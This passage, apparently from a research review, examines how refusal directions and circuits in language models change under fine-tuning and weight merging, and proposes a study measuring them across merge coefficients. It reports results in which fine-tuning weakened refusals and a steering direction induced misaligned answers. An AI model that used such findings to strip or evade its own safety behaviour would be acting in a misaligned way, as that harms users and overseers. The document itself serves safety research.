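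Real models can also lose refusals while their activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examined models in which fine-tuning on a few examples had weakened refusals. A linear probe fitted to the original Llama models' activations still separated the two kinds of prompt in the fine-tuned models, with AUROCs from 0.892 to 0.997. But base models without safety training separated the same prompts nearly as well (0.907 to 0.944) as their aligned versions did (0.946 to 0.976). This ability came mostly from pretraining, so two parents with a common base would probably both have it, and so would their merge.

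The scores in the damaged models had also moved, much like the shared shift in the table. Resetting the probe's cutoff using only harmless prompts gave accuracies from 0.45 to 0.97 on sets of 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Labeling every prompt harmful would have given an accuracy of 0.67.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures recognition and refusal separately. A probe tests whether a component's output distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a score measures how much the component pushes the activations towards refusal. After post-training, the feed-forward layers' push towards refusal became more concentrated late in the network. If a merge disturbed those late layers, the merged model could still recognise a harmful request but answer it anyway.

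### What linear features predict

If cross-task linearity holds exactly, the merged model's activations on every request are the weighted average of its parents' activations. The averages over harmful and harmless requests then combine in the same way, and so does the difference between them:

r_M(α) = (1 − α)·r_A + α·r_B

*First-Order Steering* (2026) supports this prediction. To first order, changing a model's weights has the same effect as adding a vector to its activations, and the vectors for several updates add together.

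Let c be the cosine between the parents' directions. The length of the merged direction follows from

‖r_M‖² = (1 − α)²·‖r_A‖² + α²·‖r_B‖² + 2α(1 − α)·c·‖r_A‖·‖r_B‖

For two parent directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, the predictions are:

| α | Length of merged direction | Cosine with A's direction | Cosine with B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
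| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

At the midpoint, the length and both cosines equal √((1 + c)/2), or √0.75 ≈ 0.87. The merged direction is therefore 13% shorter than either parent's, because the parts that differ between the parents partly cancel. A mixture should thus show some loss of contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

The calculation needs the full vectors, but many studies rescale refusal directions to length 1 before comparing them. Suppose B's direction is three times as long as A's and their cosine is still 0.5. An equal merge produces the exact average of the two vectors, but B seems to dominate because the merged direction has a cosine of 0.69 with A's direction and 0.97 with B's. These are the same values as in the α = 0.75 row above.

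If the merged direction lies between the parents' directions but closer to one than predicted, this is evidence that that parent dominates in this feature. The merged direction may also have a component outside the plane of the parents' directions, which could come from an interaction between the updates, a nonlinear method such as TIES, or noise. If that component points towards the base model's direction, merging has probably weakened both updates. If the merged direction has the predicted angle but is shorter than predicted, the merged model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests less strongly than a mixture would.

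If the parents' refusal directions are almost the same, the relative error from the previous section is more informative than cosine similarity. Choosing parents whose directions clearly differ is better still.

Measurement noise also makes cosines harder to interpret. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) recalculated refusal directions from resampled data and found cosines mostly above 0.9 between the results, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B models. If two independent measurements of the same model's direction have a cosine of 0.9, a true cosine of 0.87 between two models will appear as about 0.87 × 0.9 = 0.78. Someone who expected 0.87 might mistake the lower value for a departure from linearity. Using the same requests for every model removes much of the problem, because the choice of requests then affects all the directions in a similar way.

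### How the direction changes in further training

Fine-tuning moves the refusal direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten passes through the data, recalculating the direction during training. The cosine similarity between the recalculated and original directions fell gradually, with the sharpest drop during the first pass, and the direction drifted strongly in the deeper layers of all three models. The parents of a merge may therefore have different refusal directions even if neither parent's fine-tuning included safety training.

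Du and colleagues then added a training penalty for moving activations along the original direction. This reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, which they take as evidence that drift causes the loss. But the penalty also discourages the shared shift in the earlier table, a shift that doesn't change the direction, so part of the benefit could come from keeping activations on the right side of the threshold rather than from preserving the direction.

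In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) studied a closer parallel to merging. They taught Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to write code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one task after another. After each task, they merged the new LoRA adapter into the model and trained the next adapter on the result. To protect safety, they mixed 500 safety examples into each task's data and used them in two ways. Supervised replay trained the model on written refusals and helpful answers, while distillation trained it to match the original model's logits on the same examples.

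| Change from the original Mistral model, averaged over task orders | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised replay | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Distillation | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

On Mistral, distillation kept the refusal direction closer to the original, but the model trained with supervised replay complied with far fewer harmful requests. On Llama, much of the refusal after supervised replay no longer depended on the direction the researchers had extracted. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that preserving the original direction isn't a reliable sign of safe behaviour.

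This conclusion is compatible with the findings of Du and colleagues. Ordinary task training can move a model away from a refusal direction it needs, while training on refusals can give it a new one. A lower cosine doesn't distinguish between these cases. The experiment also differs from a merge of two parents because each adapter learned to work with the earlier ones, whereas the parents of a merge train separately.

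Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted a direction from 112 requests of each kind and scored its separation on the same requests. With thousands of activation values and so few requests, a difference of averages can separate even randomly labelled groups very well on the data that produced it. A test on a merged model should therefore calculate the AUROC on new requests.

Old directions can also persist alongside new ones. Coalson and Hong trained Llama-3-8B in ten rounds. In each round, they identified a refusal direction and taught the model to refuse without relying on it or on the earlier ones. In the final model, the first five directions, including the one identified before any of this training, were still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Three of the ten directions, each added on its own to the model's activations on harmless requests, reduced its compliance to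 below 10%.

A simpler version of the training, which guarded only against the latest direction, also produced several directions that could trigger refusal. Unlike those from the full method, these directions didn't work as independent backups for one another. The induction test therefore shows that a direction can trigger refusal, but not how much the model relies on it or whether another could replace it. A single extracted direction may not fully explain how a merged model refuses.

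### Circuits that change while refusal remains

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits, small sets of neurons that can produce refusals on their own. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the model's parameters. They trained the Llama-3-8B base model to refuse harmful requests and searched for a circuit at successive checkpoints, starting each search from the previous result. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared components by the number of distinct components across both.

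| Circuits compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring checkpoints, at the start of alignment | 0.98 |
| Neighbouring checkpoints, after 20 checkpoints | 0.78 |
| Base model and later checkpoints | about 0.60 |
| Independent searches at one checkpoint | 0.26 |

Yu and colleagues infer that refusal circuits drift gradually and that a model has more than one. The overlap of 0.26 in the last row makes the drift hard to interpret. It is far above chance for such small circuits but lower than the overlap between the base model and its aligned descendants. Starting each search from the previous circuit probably keeps the results similar, so the higher figures partly reflect the search method.

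A circuit overlap of 0.3 between a merge and one of its parents would be poor evidence that refusal had changed, because two searches of the same model can overlap even less. The same caution applies to the finding by Choudhary and colleagues that between four and eight attention heads were necessary in merges of refusal and grading models but not in either parent.

### Directions that work in related models

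If a direction from one fine-tune still works in another with the same base, the two models probably share some internal mechanisms, which a merge could preserve. The best evidence concerns misalignment, not refusal. In a companion post to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) calculated a misalignment direction for Qwen2.5-14B by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding it to the ordinary chat model produced up to 50% misaligned answers. They also took a direction from a model fine-tuned on medical advice and suppressed it in one fine-tuned on extreme sports. This reduced the second model's misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%, even though the two models had very different adapters.

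A second result complicates the angle test. Soligo and colleagues trained a minimal adapter that can only add multiples of one vector to the activations, and this vector also caused misalignment. Its cosine with the misalignment direction from the same layer was only 0.04, but the changes the two vectors caused in later layers had a cosine of 0.42, well above the level for random vectors. The researchers suggest that both vectors contain a shared component and a lot of noise, or that later layers turn different inputs into similar effects.

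The merged model's refusal direction could have a low cosine similarity to both parents' directions and still have the same effect. Researchers can test this by adding each parent's direction to the merged model, and the merged model's direction to each parent, then counting refusals of harmless requests. The directions need no conversion because the parents and the merged model share a base. For less closely related language models, *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers first had to learn a mapping from one model's activations to the other's.

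### Measuring the direction across a sweep

A proposed study would run the base model, both parents and merges at several coefficients on the same fixed set of harmful and harmless requests. Some studies keep only the harmful requests that the model refuses, but if each merge refuses different ones, part of the change in direction will come from the difference in requests. The harmful and harmless requests should also be similar in length, style and subject, or the direction will partly reflect those differences.

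At each coefficient, the researcher would compare the merged model's direction with the weighted average of the parents' directions. They would also record the average position of each kind of request, because a shift shared by both kinds would appear only in those positions. Repeating the measurements on a second, independent set of requests would show how much of any difference from the weighted average is noise. The researcher would then run the separation and induction tests on new requests and measure the actual refusal rates.

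Testing the refusal direction at one layer isn't enough. *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) replaced selected layers of a merged model with the base model's and found that most replacements lowered its safety scores, so the merge's safety came from many layers. The extracted direction may also fail to trigger refusal at some coefficients. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) recalculated the refusal direction during fine-tuning and found that the results were unstable and often failed causal tests. Such a failure in a merge would be ambiguous if it also occurred in the parents.

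Suppose the merged direction follows the weighted average at every coefficient, but refusals drop sharply between α = 0.5 and α = 0.6. The direction would then be a mixture of the parents' directions, but the behaviour would not be. If the average positions also changed in proportion, the cause would probably be a threshold in the later layers. The researcher could test this by adding increasing amounts of the direction to each merge and checking whether refusal returns at the same total activation.
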